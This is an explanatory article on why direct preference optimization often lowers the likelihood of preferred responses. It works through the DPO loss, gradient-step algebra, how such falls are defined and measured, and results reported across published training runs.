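# Reports of falling preferred-response likelihood in direct preference optimization

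## How DPO works and why its loss allows both responses to fall

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has marked one response as better. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), then the usual way to fit a model to people's preferences. Developers of open models adopted it quickly. In *Lecture 6* of a course on RLHF, Nathan Lambert dates the surge to autumn 2023, with Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, and lists Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both from 2025, among later models that used it. He also thinks most laboratories now have the engineers to run other methods with higher peak performance.

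In many published DPO runs, the model becomes less likely to write the preferred responses, contrary to what one would expect from the training. The probability of the preferred response falls and that of the rejected response falls further, while the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) still improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. In other runs, the probability of the preferred response stays about the same or rises. The DPO loss can decrease in all of these cases, as its algebra shows.

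### Pairs, starting model and reference model

Each item in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Training software and many papers call the preferred response "chosen", and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) also gives "winning" and "losing" as common names for the two responses. In the original recipe, the starting model writes both responses and people then label them. Pairs are called on-policy data when the model being trained wrote the responses. Many developers instead reuse a public dataset, whose responses came from other models or from people.

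DPO usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate given responses. These can be the preferred responses from the DPO dataset or unrelated material. The developer then freezes a copy of the resulting model, called the reference model, and DPO measures all change against it.

DPO measures the log-probability of responses. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and gives each a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of their natural logarithms, measured in nats. A 200-token response whose tokens have a typical probability of 0.61 has a log-probability of about −100 nats, since ln 0.61 is roughly −0.5. Its probability is then around 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which is normal for a text of that length. A fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.72.

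### From a reward to the loss

RLHF has two stages after SFT. Developers first fit a reward model to the labelled pairs, so that it gives a score r(x, y) to any response y. They then use reinforcement learning to raise the expected score of the language model's responses, minus a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. The setting beta (β) is the weight of that penalty. The best possible solution to the second stage has a simple form:

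π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability of response y to prompt x, and π\*(y|x) is the ideal trained model's. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over everything the model could write, which is too expensive to be practical. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by solving the equation for the reward:

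r(x, y) = β · ln( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · ln Z(x)

They put this into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that a labeller prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both rewards contain the same β · ln Z(x), and the subtraction removes it. For a single pair, the DPO loss is what remains:

L = −ln σ( β · ln( π_θ(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β · ln( π_θ(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

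π_θ is the model in training and θ stands for its parameters. σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts θ to lower the average of L over the dataset.

A response's implicit reward is β times the difference between its log-probability under the trained model and under the reference model. The margin, m, is the implicit reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The loss is −ln σ(m), or equivalently ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and it shrinks towards zero as m grows. At the first step the two models are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is ln 2, about 0.693. A sample log in Thinking Machines' *dpo guide* has a loss of 0.684 about 8 percent of the way through a run, still close to the starting value.

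Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarising Reddit posts. An older version of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation page gives 0.1 to 0.5 as the typical range. Beta converts changes in log-probability, measured in nats, into reward, so a reward margin of 3 requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to change by 30 nats at a beta of 0.1, but by only 6 nats at 0.5.

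Cancelling Z(x) reduces the computation DPO needs, but it also removes the absolute level of the implicit rewards from the loss. Adding the same amount to both rewards leaves m unchanged. Rafailov and colleagues describe this as a well-known under-specification of the Bradley–Terry family. They answer that among all the reward functions that differ only by such a shift, exactly one has the form β · ln(π/π_ref), because a model's probabilities must add up to one. But that argument fixes the level only if the reward differences between all possible responses are known, and a dataset with one pair per prompt provides only one difference for each prompt. Both responses in the pair can therefore lose probability to the enormous number of other responses the model could write, none of which appear in the loss.

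A preferred response can lose probability even in the ideal solution. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The reference model gives each a probability of one third, and beta is 1. The formula for π\* gives A a probability of 0.67, B 0.24 and C 0.09. A labeller who compares B with C will tend to prefer B, but B's probability still falls from 0.33 to 0.24 because A has a higher reward. In general, a response gains probability only if its reward exceeds β · ln Z(x), a kind of average reward over the reference model's responses, weighted towards high rewards.

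So a fall does not by itself mean that training has gone wrong. If the starting model already writes better responses than the dataset contains, both responses in a pair ought to lose probability. Hugging Face's open training library, TRL, offers a variant loss for this case that pushes both responses down, the rejected one harder. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) worry about the opposite case. When the preferred responses come from a stronger model, or are human demonstrations of mathematics or code, developers want the model to become more likely to produce them, or at least no less likely. The DPO loss has the same form in both cases.

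### The logged quantities and a worked example

Most people who run DPO see these quantities as curves in a training log. Hugging Face's current *DPO Trainer* page lists TRL's names for them, and PyTorch's torchtune library computes the two implicit rewards with the same formula. The table uses these names for one invented pair of responses, with beta set to 0.1. Both responses start with a log-probability of −100 nats. By the end of training, the preferred response has fallen to −110 and the rejected one to −140.

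| Name in the log | Quantity | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| logps/chosen | log-probability of the preferred response | −100 | −110 |
| logps/rejected | log-probability of the rejected response | −100 | −140 |
| rewards/chosen | implicit reward of the preferred response | 0 | −1 |
| rewards/rejected | implicit reward of the rejected response | 0 | −4 |
| rewards/margins | the margin | 0 | 3 |
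| rewards/accuracies | share of pairs with a positive margin | 0 | 1 |
| loss | ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ) | 0.693 | 0.049 |

The preferred response's log-probability has fallen by 10 nats, so its implicit reward is 0.1 × (−10) = −1. The rejected response's has fallen by 40 nats, so its implicit reward is −4. The margin is therefore −1 − (−4) = 3, and the loss is ln(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.049. The pair has a low loss and a positive margin, and it counts as correct in the accuracy metric, even though the model is now about 22,000 times less likely to write the preferred response.

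Only logps/chosen and rewards/chosen show the fall. rewards/chosen is quicker to read because TRL uses the pre-DPO model as the reference unless the user supplies another. With that default, a negative value means the preferred response has become less likely since training began, and dividing the value by beta gives the change in log-probability in nats. The word "rewards" confuses some users. In a 2025 thread on Hugging Face's forum, *DPO - Metric Interpretation*, a user whose run had reached +15 for the preferred response and −35 for the rejected one asked what the numbers meant, since they were plainly not probabilities. They are changes in log-probability multiplied by beta, so the preferred response had become more likely in that run, whatever the value of beta.

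Many other outcomes would have given the invented pair the same loss. Each row below has a margin of 3 and a loss of 0.049.

| Preferred ends at | Rejected ends at | Implicit rewards | Probability of the preferred response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −110 | −140 | −1 and −4 | divided by about 22,000 |
| −100 | −130 | 0 and −3 | unchanged |
| −85 | −115 | +1.5 and −1.5 | multiplied by about 3.3 million |
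| −60 | −90 | +4 and +1 | multiplied by about 2 × 10¹⁷ |

The loss does not favour any of these rows over the others. Razin and colleagues note more generally, in a footnote to their definition of likelihood displacement, that minimising the loss only requires the gap between the two log-probabilities to grow. In *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the textbook chapter that accompanies his lecture, Lambert describes the first row's pattern, in which both probabilities fall but the rejected one falls further, as one of DPO's core issues. TRL's documentation also says that the margin typically widens because the rejected response loses probability, not because the preferred one gains it.

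A positive margin also doesn't mean that the model finds the preferred response more probable than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −120 to the preferred response and −100 to the rejected one. If training moves them to −118 and −108, the margin with β = 0.1 is 0.1 × (2 + 8) = 1. The pair counts as correct in rewards/accuracies, although the rejected response's log-probability is still 10 nats higher. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) uses the term "pessimistic pairs" for pairs that the reference model ranks wrongly, and criticises DPO for reducing the training signal on them too early, as soon as the model's gap exceeds the reference model's. A run can have this weakness without a fall in the preferred response's likelihood, and vice versa.

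### A single training step

The loss permits a fall, but that alone does not explain why training should end in the first row of the table rather than the third. Explaining that requires looking at how a training step changes the two log-probabilities.

Write g⁺ for the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability. It is a list with one number per model parameter, and each number gives the rate at which the log-probability changes as that parameter changes. Write g⁻ for the same list for the rejected response. To lower the loss on one pair, gradient descent moves the parameters in the direction

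β · σ(−m) · (g⁺ − g⁻)

The factor σ(−m) is a weight that depends only on the margin. It is 0.5 at the start and about 0.047 at a margin of 3, so the pair in the example moves the parameters about a tenth as strongly at the end as at the beginning, for the same gradients. Rafailov and colleagues found that some such weight is necessary, because when they simply maximised one log-probability and minimised the other without it, the model answered requests for summaries with long runs of a single repeated word. But the weight does not prevent the preferred response's log-probability from falling. A pair with log-probabilities of −110 and −140 gets the same weight as a pair at −85 and −115.

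Rafailov and colleagues explained the bracket intuitively: the g⁺ term raises the likelihood of the preferred response and the −g⁻ term lowers that of the rejected one. Each term does so taken alone. The difficulty is that both responses depend on the same parameters, so a change that pushes the rejected response down also moves the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues worked out by how much. To a first approximation, a small step changes any quantity by the inner product of that quantity's gradient with the step, meaning that one multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. With a learning rate η, and with C standing for η · β · σ(−m), which is always positive, this gives

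change in ln π_θ(y⁺|x) ≈ C · ( ‖g⁺‖² − g⁺·g⁻ )

change in ln π_θ(y⁻|x) ≈ C · ( g⁺·g⁻ − ‖g⁻‖² )

The squared norm ‖g⁺‖² measures how sensitive the preferred response's likelihood is to the parameters. The inner product g⁺·g⁻ is large and positive when the same parameter changes would make both responses more likely. The first term raises the preferred response's likelihood, and the second lowers it when positive. The likelihood therefore falls when g⁺·g⁻ is larger than ‖g⁺‖².

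Subtracting the second line from the first gives C · ‖g⁺ − g⁻‖², which is never negative. To this approximation, each step therefore widens the gap or leaves it unchanged, regardless of whether each response becomes more or less likely.

The approximation covers one small step of plain gradient descent on one pair. Real runs average over batches of different pairs, take thousands of steps and use optimisers that rescale each parameter's update. The approximation can also give the wrong direction of change. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an early and very small language model, on artificial sentiment labels, and in some of those runs the preferred response fell even though their condition for a rise was met. They suggest that the first-order approximation was too loose in those runs. It is more useful for explaining what pulls the preferred response down than for predicting the outcome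 of a particular run.

The preferred response cannot fall while the rejected one rises, because the gap would then shrink. That leaves three cases, here with small made-up numbers and C left out:

- **They part.** The inner product is smaller than both squared norms, so the preferred response rises and the rejected one falls. With ‖g⁺‖² = 4, ‖g⁻‖² = 9 and g⁺·g⁻ = 1, the changes are +3 and −8.
- **Both fall, the rejected response by more.** The inner product is larger than ‖g⁺‖² but smaller than ‖g⁻‖². With the same norms and g⁺·g⁻ = 5, the changes are −1 and −4. This case needs the rejected response to have the larger gradient, which Yuan and colleagues report seeing often.
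- **Both rise, the preferred response by more.** The inner product is larger than ‖g⁻‖² but smaller than ‖g⁺‖². With ‖g⁺‖² = 9, ‖g⁻‖² = 4 and g⁺·g⁻ = 5, the changes are +4 and +1.

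## What counts as a fall, and how to measure its size

Razin and colleagues gave likelihood displacement a formal definition, which they number Definition 1. Write π_init for the model before preference training, π_fin for the model afterwards, and D for the dataset of pairs it trained on. Displacement has occurred if the training loss is lower at the end than at the start and

(1/|D|) · Σ ln π_fin(y⁺|x) < (1/|D|) · Σ ln π_init(y⁺|x)

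The sums run over all |D| pairs in the dataset. Displacement means that both the loss and the mean log-probability of the preferred responses fell between the start and end of training. For a single pair, displacement has occurred if ln π_fin(y⁺|x) < ln π_init(y⁺|x).

The condition on the loss excludes unstable runs, which can make every response in the dataset less likely without teaching the model any preference. In their experiments with one-word answers, Razin and colleagues dropped every run whose loss rose at any step, so that they would not mistake instability for displacement.

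Definition 1 has no minimum size, so falls of 0.1 nat and 100 nats both count. It also places no condition on the rejected response, whereas *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (Im, Danieli and colleagues, 2026) describes displacement as a simultaneous drop in the likelihood of both responses. For an ordinary DPO run the two descriptions agree. The loss for a pair is a convex function of its margin, so the average loss over a dataset is never smaller than the loss at the average margin. An average loss below its starting value of ln 2 therefore requires a positive average margin, so if the preferred responses have lost log-probability on average, the rejected ones have lost more.

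Other papers use stronger or narrower definitions. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) defines "probability displacement" as DPO's tendency to take the probability of both responses to zero. A run in which the log-probability of the preferred responses falls by 5 nats and then levels off meets Definition 1 but not this one. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) uses "absolute drift" when both log-probabilities decrease, and "squeezing" when they decrease and probability also concentrates on outputs that were already highly probable. The two logged curves are not enough to detect squeezing, because the probability goes to responses outside the pair.

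### The same fall in different units

If the log-probability of a 200-token preferred response falls from −100 to −120 nats, the model has become e²⁰, or about 485 million, times less likely to write that exact text. Spread evenly, the loss is 0.1 nat per token, which lowers a typical token's probability from 0.61 to 0.55. Both figures describe the same change, though the first sounds more alarming. Even before the fall, the exact text was so improbable that nobody would have seen the model produce it.

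Papers could plot this one fall in any of the following ways.

| Quantity on the vertical axis | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| log-probability of the whole response | −100 | −120 |
| length-normalised log-probability | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| implicit reward, beta 0.1 | 0 | −2 |
| implicit reward, beta 0.5 | 0 | −10 |
| per-token implicit reward, beta 5 | 0 | −0.5 |

The last row follows *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model whose developers replaced the sum over tokens in the DPO reward with a mean. They did so because a sum makes the reward gap between two responses of different lengths depend partly on length. They set beta to 5 instead of the usual 0.1. For a 200-token response, this is equivalent to using a sum with a beta of 5/200 = 0.025, so the reward is a quarter as large as under the usual setting.

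Converting a per-token reward back to nats means multiplying by the number of tokens as well as dividing by beta.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tracks GPT-2 Medium, a small, old model, through 1,000 epochs (complete passes) over 100 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences between chatbot replies. Between the first and last epochs, the mean log-probability of the preferred responses fell from −247.2 to −308.3 nats, and that of the rejected responses fell from −258.9 to −436.9. The preferred responses' drop of 61.1 nats would appear as an implicit reward of about −6 at a beta of 0.1 and about −31 at 0.5. A response that fell by exactly this average amount became about 3 × 10²⁶ times less likely, but individual responses may be far from the average.

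Falls are also uneven within a response. Im and colleagues examined individual tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct after DPO on UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset. Most tokens' log-probabilities had moved by less than 2.5 nats in either direction, but the largest loss on any one token in a response was most often about 10 nats. The 20-nat fall in the example, a mean of 0.1 nat per token, could therefore come from small losses across all 200 tokens or from 10-nat losses on only two. Im and colleagues think this unevenness explains how DPO can improve a model's writing while making the preferred responses less likely.

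### Choices that change the verdict

Papers that report a falling "chosen likelihood" differ in what they measure. At least five choices vary, and each can turn a fall into a rise. The hypothetical examples below all assume that the loss went down.

The mean log-probability of preferred responses can fall even when most of them become more likely. Suppose nine out of ten preferred responses gain 2 nats and the tenth loses 40. The mean falls by 2.2 nats, so the run meets Definition 1. Long responses are the most likely to dominate the mean because their log-probabilities are sums over more tokens.

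Length normalisation divides each response's change in log-probability by its number of tokens, which preserves the sign of each change but can reverse the sign of the mean over a dataset. Suppose a 20-token response gains 4 nats and a 400-token response loses 20. The mean whole-response log-probability falls by 8 nats. Per token, the short response gains 0.2 nats and the long one loses 0.05, so the mean length-normalised log-probability rises by 0.075.

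The likelihood of a preferred response can fall even when the token that makes it preferable becomes more likely. Yuan and colleagues analysed a simplified model trained on two responses that differ in one token in the middle. To a first approximation, a DPO step leaves the probabilities of the tokens before that point unchanged, makes the preferred response's differing token more likely, and makes the shared tokens after it less likely. If the shared ending is long enough, these decreases outweigh the increase, and the likelihood of the whole response falls.

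Whether likelihood falls can also depend on which data are measured. Definition 1 uses the pairs the model trained on. Yuan and colleagues plotted log-probabilities on an evaluation set of Reddit summaries, and *LIONs* (2024), a study of how to tune alignment training, used a fixed set of unseen pairs. If a model trains for several epochs and partly memorises the preferred responses, those responses might gain 5 nats while unseen preferred responses lose 3. Under Definition 1, that run would count as a rise, but an evaluation curve would show a fall. The reverse could happen if the model had already learned to imitate the training set's preferred responses during SFT, since they would start with an unusually high likelihood and have further to drop.

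Whether a response counts as having fallen also depends on which points in training are compared. A response whose log-probability goes from −100 to −90 and then to −95 has fallen by 5 nats from its peak but risen by 5 since the start. In the vision-language runs of *ACPO* (2026), for example, the preferred response's reward under standard DPO rises at first and declines markedly after step 1,000. Razin and colleagues' single-token results give the largest drop between any two steps, not the change from start to finish. For Gemma-2B trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", they list a drop in the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.77. Yet after 100 steps that probability was on average 0.71 higher than before DPO, which is a rise under their Definition 1.

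An implicit reward measures change since the start of training only if the reference model is the starting model. The survey by Liu and colleagues covers variants with no reference model and variants that start each round with the previous round's model as the reference. Suppose the log-probability of a preferred response rises by 6 nats in one round and falls by 4 in the next. If the reference is updated between rounds, the second round's log shows a fall of 4 nats, although the log-probability is still 2 nats above its original level.

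When SFT comes before DPO, "the start" can mean the start of SFT or the start of DPO. If a preferred response has a log-probability of −150 in the base model, −110 after SFT and −125 after DPO, its log-probability fell by 15 nats during DPO but rose by 25 over the whole of training. Definition 1 covers only the preference stage, so this is a fall. For someone who wants to know whether the finished model is more likely than the base model to write such responses, it is a rise.

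### Comparing curves from different papers

Graph labels often don't show which combination of these choices a paper used. *InfoPO* (2025) reports that the "likelihood" of Llama3-8B's preferred responses "drops below zero" under DPO. A probability can't be negative, and the log-probability of a response can't start above zero, so the curve must show something else, presumably the log-ratio to a reference model. *From r to Q* (2024), a theoretical study of DPO that discusses declining likelihoods, plots implicit rewards and labels them as such.

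Units can differ within a single figure. Yuan and colleagues compared several preference losses, plotting length-normalised log-probabilities for SimPO and IPO and whole-response log-probabilities for the rest. They note that TRL's version of IPO averages over tokens. For a 200-token response, a drop of 0.1 in a length-normalised panel is a drop of 20 over the whole response, which is larger than a drop of 10 in a whole-response panel.

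Falls measured in the same units may still not be comparable. When Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT to refuse unsafe requests, the log-likelihood of its preferred responses fell by a mean of 59.2 nats, almost the same as the 61.1 nats in the GPT-2 Medium run. But the Gemma figure comes from one pass over roughly 370 prompts, and the GPT-2 figure from a thousand passes over 100 pairs. Response length also matters, since a fall of 60 nats is 1.2 nats per token for a 50-token refusal and 0.24 for a 250-token answer.

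Repeated runs of the same experiment can also differ widely. Llama-3-8B-Instruct lost a mean of 48.1 nats in the same refusal experiment, with a standard deviation of 22.1 across three runs. A difference of 10 or 20 nats between two papers that each ran their experiment once may therefore be due entirely to variation between runs, rather than to their choice of models or data.

To compare falls fairly, a reader needs the change in the preferred response's log-likelihood since the start of DPO, in nats, along with the response lengths, the data split, the amount of training and, if the graph shows rewards, beta. A reader who has only a curve and a label can sometimes tell the direction of the change but seldom its size.

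### Ranking errors and plateaus

A fall is a drop in the preferred response's probability during training. It differs from a ranking failure, in which the trained model still gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one. Razin and colleagues treat the two as distinct, and credit Angelica Chen and colleagues (2024) with showing that DPO can fail to correct a model's rankings. Razin and colleagues also note that the preferred response often remains more probable than the rejected one even when its probability falls, as happened in their own experiments.

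The GPT-2 Medium run shows the same pattern on average. Its preferred responses lost 61.1 nats, but their lead over the rejected ones grew from 11.7 to 128.6 nats. A preferred response can also rise and still rank below the rejected one, as in the earlier example, where the preferred response moved from −120 to −118 and the rejected one from −100 to −108.

Rankings also depend on response length. A 300-token preferred response at −0.5 nat per token has a log-probability of −150, below the −80 of a 100-token rejected response at −0.8 nat per token. The model therefore ranks the pair wrongly by whole-response probability but correctly by length-normalised probability. Neither ranking shows whether the preferred response's likelihood has fallen.

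The *LIONs* experiments measured the gap between the two responses' probabilities in each pair, before and after training. Many of the best models widened the gap on pairs they already ranked correctly and also improved on pairs they had ranked wrongly. Overtrained models changed more on the wrongly ranked pairs, but often did worse on those they had ranked correctly. These gaps are useful evidence about what a model has learned to distinguish, but they cannot establish that the preferred response's probability fell, because a gap can widen whether that probability falls or rises.

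A plateau in the preferred response's likelihood does not count as a fall. The modified training method in *ACPO* raises the preferred response's implicit reward by about 8.5 and then holds it there. Im and colleagues' modified loss, N-DPO, keeps the likelihood of the preferred responses similar throughout training. In neither case does the model become markedly less likely to write the preferred responses, though both curves can look like failures to learn on a graph that also shows a widening margin.

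Nearly flat curves are harder to classify. Definition 1 has no threshold, so a final change of −0.5 nat formally counts as displacement even if a different random seed would have made the change positive.

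## How often the fall appears across models and datasets

Most published DPO curves show the likelihood of the preferred response falling. The models range from a few hundred million to 70 billion parameters, and the tasks include chat, summarising Reddit posts and school mathematics. But in some runs the likelihood holds steady or rises, and several of these runs use the same dataset, or all the same training settings, as a run in which it falls.

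### Language models in 2025 and 2026

*Gradient-Gated DPO* has one of the broader recent comparisons. It applies plain DPO to two small models, Pythia-410M and Qwen-0.5B, and two with about seven billion parameters, LLaMA-7B and Qwen1.5-7B. The datasets are HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback. Each model went through SFT, then five or six epochs of DPO with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷.

The paper reports the change in the preferred response's log-likelihood for five of the eight combinations. On HH-RLHF, it was −11.90 nats for Pythia-410M, −6.24 for Qwen1.5-7B and only −0.06 for LLaMA-7B. On UltraFeedback, it was −7.33 for Pythia-410M and +1.13 for LLaMA-7B. Qwen1.5-7B and LLaMA-7B are about the same size and were trained on the same pairs, so size alone does not determine whether the likelihood falls.

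LLaMA-7B's steadiness partly reflects how little it learned. The log-likelihood of its rejected responses fell by only 0.88 nats on HH-RLHF, so the gap between preferred and rejected responses grew by 0.82 nats. With a beta of 0.1, that is a margin of 0.08. A pair with this margin has a loss of about 0.65, compared with 0.693 at the start. The paper also reports the weight that DPO gives each pair, which shrinks as the model learns to separate the two responses. It shrank by 3.7 percent for LLaMA-7B and by 43.5 percent for Pythia-410M.

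Undertraining doesn't explain everything, though. For each nat the gap widened, the log-likelihood of preferred responses fell by about 0.8 nats in Pythia-410M, 1.5 in Qwen1.5-7B and 0.07 in LLaMA-7B. Qwen1.5-7B had the largest fall by this measure, although its total fall was about half of Pythia-410M's.

These figures don't exactly match the quantity in Definition 1, because they come from held-out prompts and average over several versions of each preferred response, including a paraphrase and a reformatted copy. A fall in this average is good evidence that the model has moved away from a group of similar answers, not just one exact wording. The size of the fall is less certain. An appendix gives a change of −4.84 for plain DPO on Pythia-410M, reportedly with the same training budget of 5,001 pairs and five epochs. Both figures for plain DPO are clearly negative, but they differ by a factor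 of about two and a half. The figure for the paper's own method also differs, at +3.50 in the appendix instead of +1.17, so the measure or the runs may not have been the same.

The Pythia-410M run also gives some idea of where the probability went. The log-probability of unrelated text, such as answers to other prompts and shuffled words, fell by 27.55 nats, more than twice as much as that of the preferred responses. The log-probability of the model's most likely output rose by 5.85 nats.

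*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* tracks individual responses as well as the average, which can hide large variation between them. Its main experiment trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with a better and a worse summary of each. The run used a beta of 0.01, a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. The average log-probability of the dataset's approximately 92,900 preferred summaries fell. Of the summaries that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.99 percent fell again in the second, and 99.63 percent fell in every epoch.

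The pattern was different for a smaller model, Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct, on UltraFeedback. Of the preferred responses whose likelihood fell in the first epoch, 93.72 percent had another fall in the second, but only 39.99 percent had a fall in every epoch through the third, and 35.57 percent through the fourth. More than half therefore stopped falling in likelihood in the third epoch, though they may still have ended with a lower likelihood than they started with.

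These percentages cover only responses that fell in the first epoch, so they don't measure how many responses did so. They are more useful as a warning about short runs. Someone extrapolating from the first epoch would have been right about the direction of nearly all these responses for the rest of training in the Llama run, but wrong about most of them in the Qwen run. Both the model and the dataset changed between the runs, so either could explain the difference.

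In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) studied Baichuan2, a Chinese and English model family, at 13 and 33 billion parameters. They consider it typical for the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses to fall during DPO training. To illustrate this, they built a tiny network that chooses among ten responses to each of four prompts. The preferred responses became more likely at first and then less likely, while the two responses that appeared in no training pair became more likely.

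That experiment ran for up to 2,000 epochs, whereas Yan and colleagues note that a real DPO run typically lasts one. They also say that the effects are weaker and harder to see in real language models. The tiny network shows that a rise can turn into a fall with enough training, but not how often real runs get that far.

### Vision-language models

*ACPO* ran DPO on the 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of InternVL3-Instruct, a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text. Both versions had gone through SFT but no earlier preference training. The developers built about 320,000 pairs. For image descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the preferred responses and the SFT model wrote the rejected ones, sometimes without seeing the image. For multiple-choice questions and text recognition, the developers sampled at least 32 responses to each prompt and sorted them by correctness. Other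 pairs contrasted responses that followed a required format with ones that broke it. Training lasted one epoch, about 10,000 steps, with a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶.

The preferred response's implicit reward peaked around step 1,000 and then declined to about +2, while the rejected response's finished at about −25. At a beta of 0.1, a reward of +2 means that the preferred responses' log-likelihood ended about 20 nats higher than under the reference model. They were still far more likely than at the start, which is a rise under Definition 1. *ACPO* nevertheless presents this result as likelihood displacement, and its overview diagram shows both likelihoods drifting downwards.

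The rise may be smaller than 20 nats. For its own modified method, *ACPO* reports a final reward of about +10 in one place and a gain of about 8.5 over the initial value in another. These figures would agree if the first logged reward was about 1.5 instead of zero. If plain DPO started at the same value, its reward still rose, but by only about 0.5, or 5 nats.

The paper attributes an increase in hallucination (describing things that are not in the image) to the decline. On POPE, which tests for this, the 14-billion-parameter model's score dropped from 88.48 to 86.89 after DPO, while its score on MM-IFEval, which tests instruction following, rose from 0.480 to 0.500. The preferred responses were more likely at the end of training than at the start, so a net loss of likelihood can't explain the lower POPE score. The drop from the peak might, but testing that would require POPE scores from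 around step 1,000 as well as from the end.

### The runs of 2023 and 2024

The pattern appeared in training logs before it had a name. Yan and colleagues trace the observation to a log that Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the original DPO paper, put online in 2023. In that log, the preferred and rejected responses both tended to become less likely, while tokens in neither response became more likely.

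More people encountered the same puzzle through Zephyr, a series of chat models that Hugging Face made from Mistral-7B in 2023. In *Why the chosen rewards are negative?*, a user named GeneZC asked why the logged rewards of both the preferred and rejected responses were negative even though the margin between them was positive. GeneZC correctly inferred that the preferred responses had become less likely, which seemed unreasonable for a method meant to favour them.

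GeneZC suggested that DPO makes the model concentrate on some tokens, while the reference model emphasizes all tokens equally. Later token-level measurements by Im and colleagues fit part of this suggestion, showing that a few tokens can account for much of a response's loss. But the signs alone don't require this explanation, because the DPO loss permits them.

In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied which kinds of preference training work best and why. One feature they compared was the "negative gradient", a part of the loss that lowers the likelihood of some responses. DPO has one, unlike training that only imitates preferred responses. They found that methods with a negative gradient, or with fresh samples from the model during training, generally did better than methods with neither. They therefore regard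 lowering the likelihood of rejected responses as one of DPO's strengths.

Their two full-scale DPO runs had opposite effects on the preferred response. With Pythia-1.4B on AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions with preference labels, both the preferred and rejected responses became less likely. With Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback, the preferred response became more likely. Mistral-7B is about five times as large, but it also comes from a different family and trained on different data, so the two runs can't show that larger models are less prone to the fall. The results in *Gradient-Gated DPO* add to the doubt, because the preferred response's log-likelihood fell by 6 nats in one seven-billion-parameter model and barely changed in the other.

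The rise in Mistral-7B is harder to reconcile with Zephyr's negative preferred rewards, because Tajwar and colleagues describe their setup as the same as Zephyr's, which also used Mistral-7B and UltraFeedback. A different SFT checkpoint, a longer run, or a log from held-out pairs instead of training pairs could reverse the sign. GeneZC's post includes only the signs of the rewards, so it can't be used to choose between these explanations. The names of the model and dataset are not enough to predict the direction of the change.

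Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, give the clearest early case of an unwelcome fall. They trained Llama-2-70B-chat to solve GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. For each of about 7,500 problems, they sampled 30 worked solutions from the model. Solutions with the right final answer could serve as preferred responses, and those with a wrong answer as rejected ones. They also added the human-written solution to the preferred group in case the model had found no correct one. This produced 55,000 to 60,000 pairs, most of them made up of the model's own solutions.

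Plain DPO on these pairs made the preferred solutions less likely. The run used a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of 7 × 10⁻⁷ and at most 5,000 steps of 16 pairs. The fall was larger when Pang and colleagues repeated the run from a model that had first gone through SFT on the same preferred solutions. In both runs the gap between preferred and rejected solutions kept widening, as minimizing the loss requires.

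The model still solved more new math problems after training, even though the correct solutions it trained on became less likely. Its accuracy on the GSM8K test was 55.6 percent before training, 61.8 percent after plain DPO and 60.3 percent after SFT followed by DPO. It might have improved further if the likelihood of those solutions had not fallen, since the same DPO run with an NLL term made them more likely and reached 73.1 percent.

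Pang and colleagues also plotted SFT alone, and those curves show that a rise in preferred-response likelihood does not guarantee good results. SFT on the preferred solutions made them more likely, but it raised the likelihood of the rejected solutions almost as much. Accuracy was 65.2 percent, better than plain DPO but well below DPO with the NLL term. SFT on the human-written solutions hardly changed the likelihood of the preferred solutions and reached 63.5 percent accuracy.

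Plain DPO lowered the likelihood of the preferred responses on one reasoning task in the paper, but raised it very slightly on the other two, ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions) and MATH (competition math problems).

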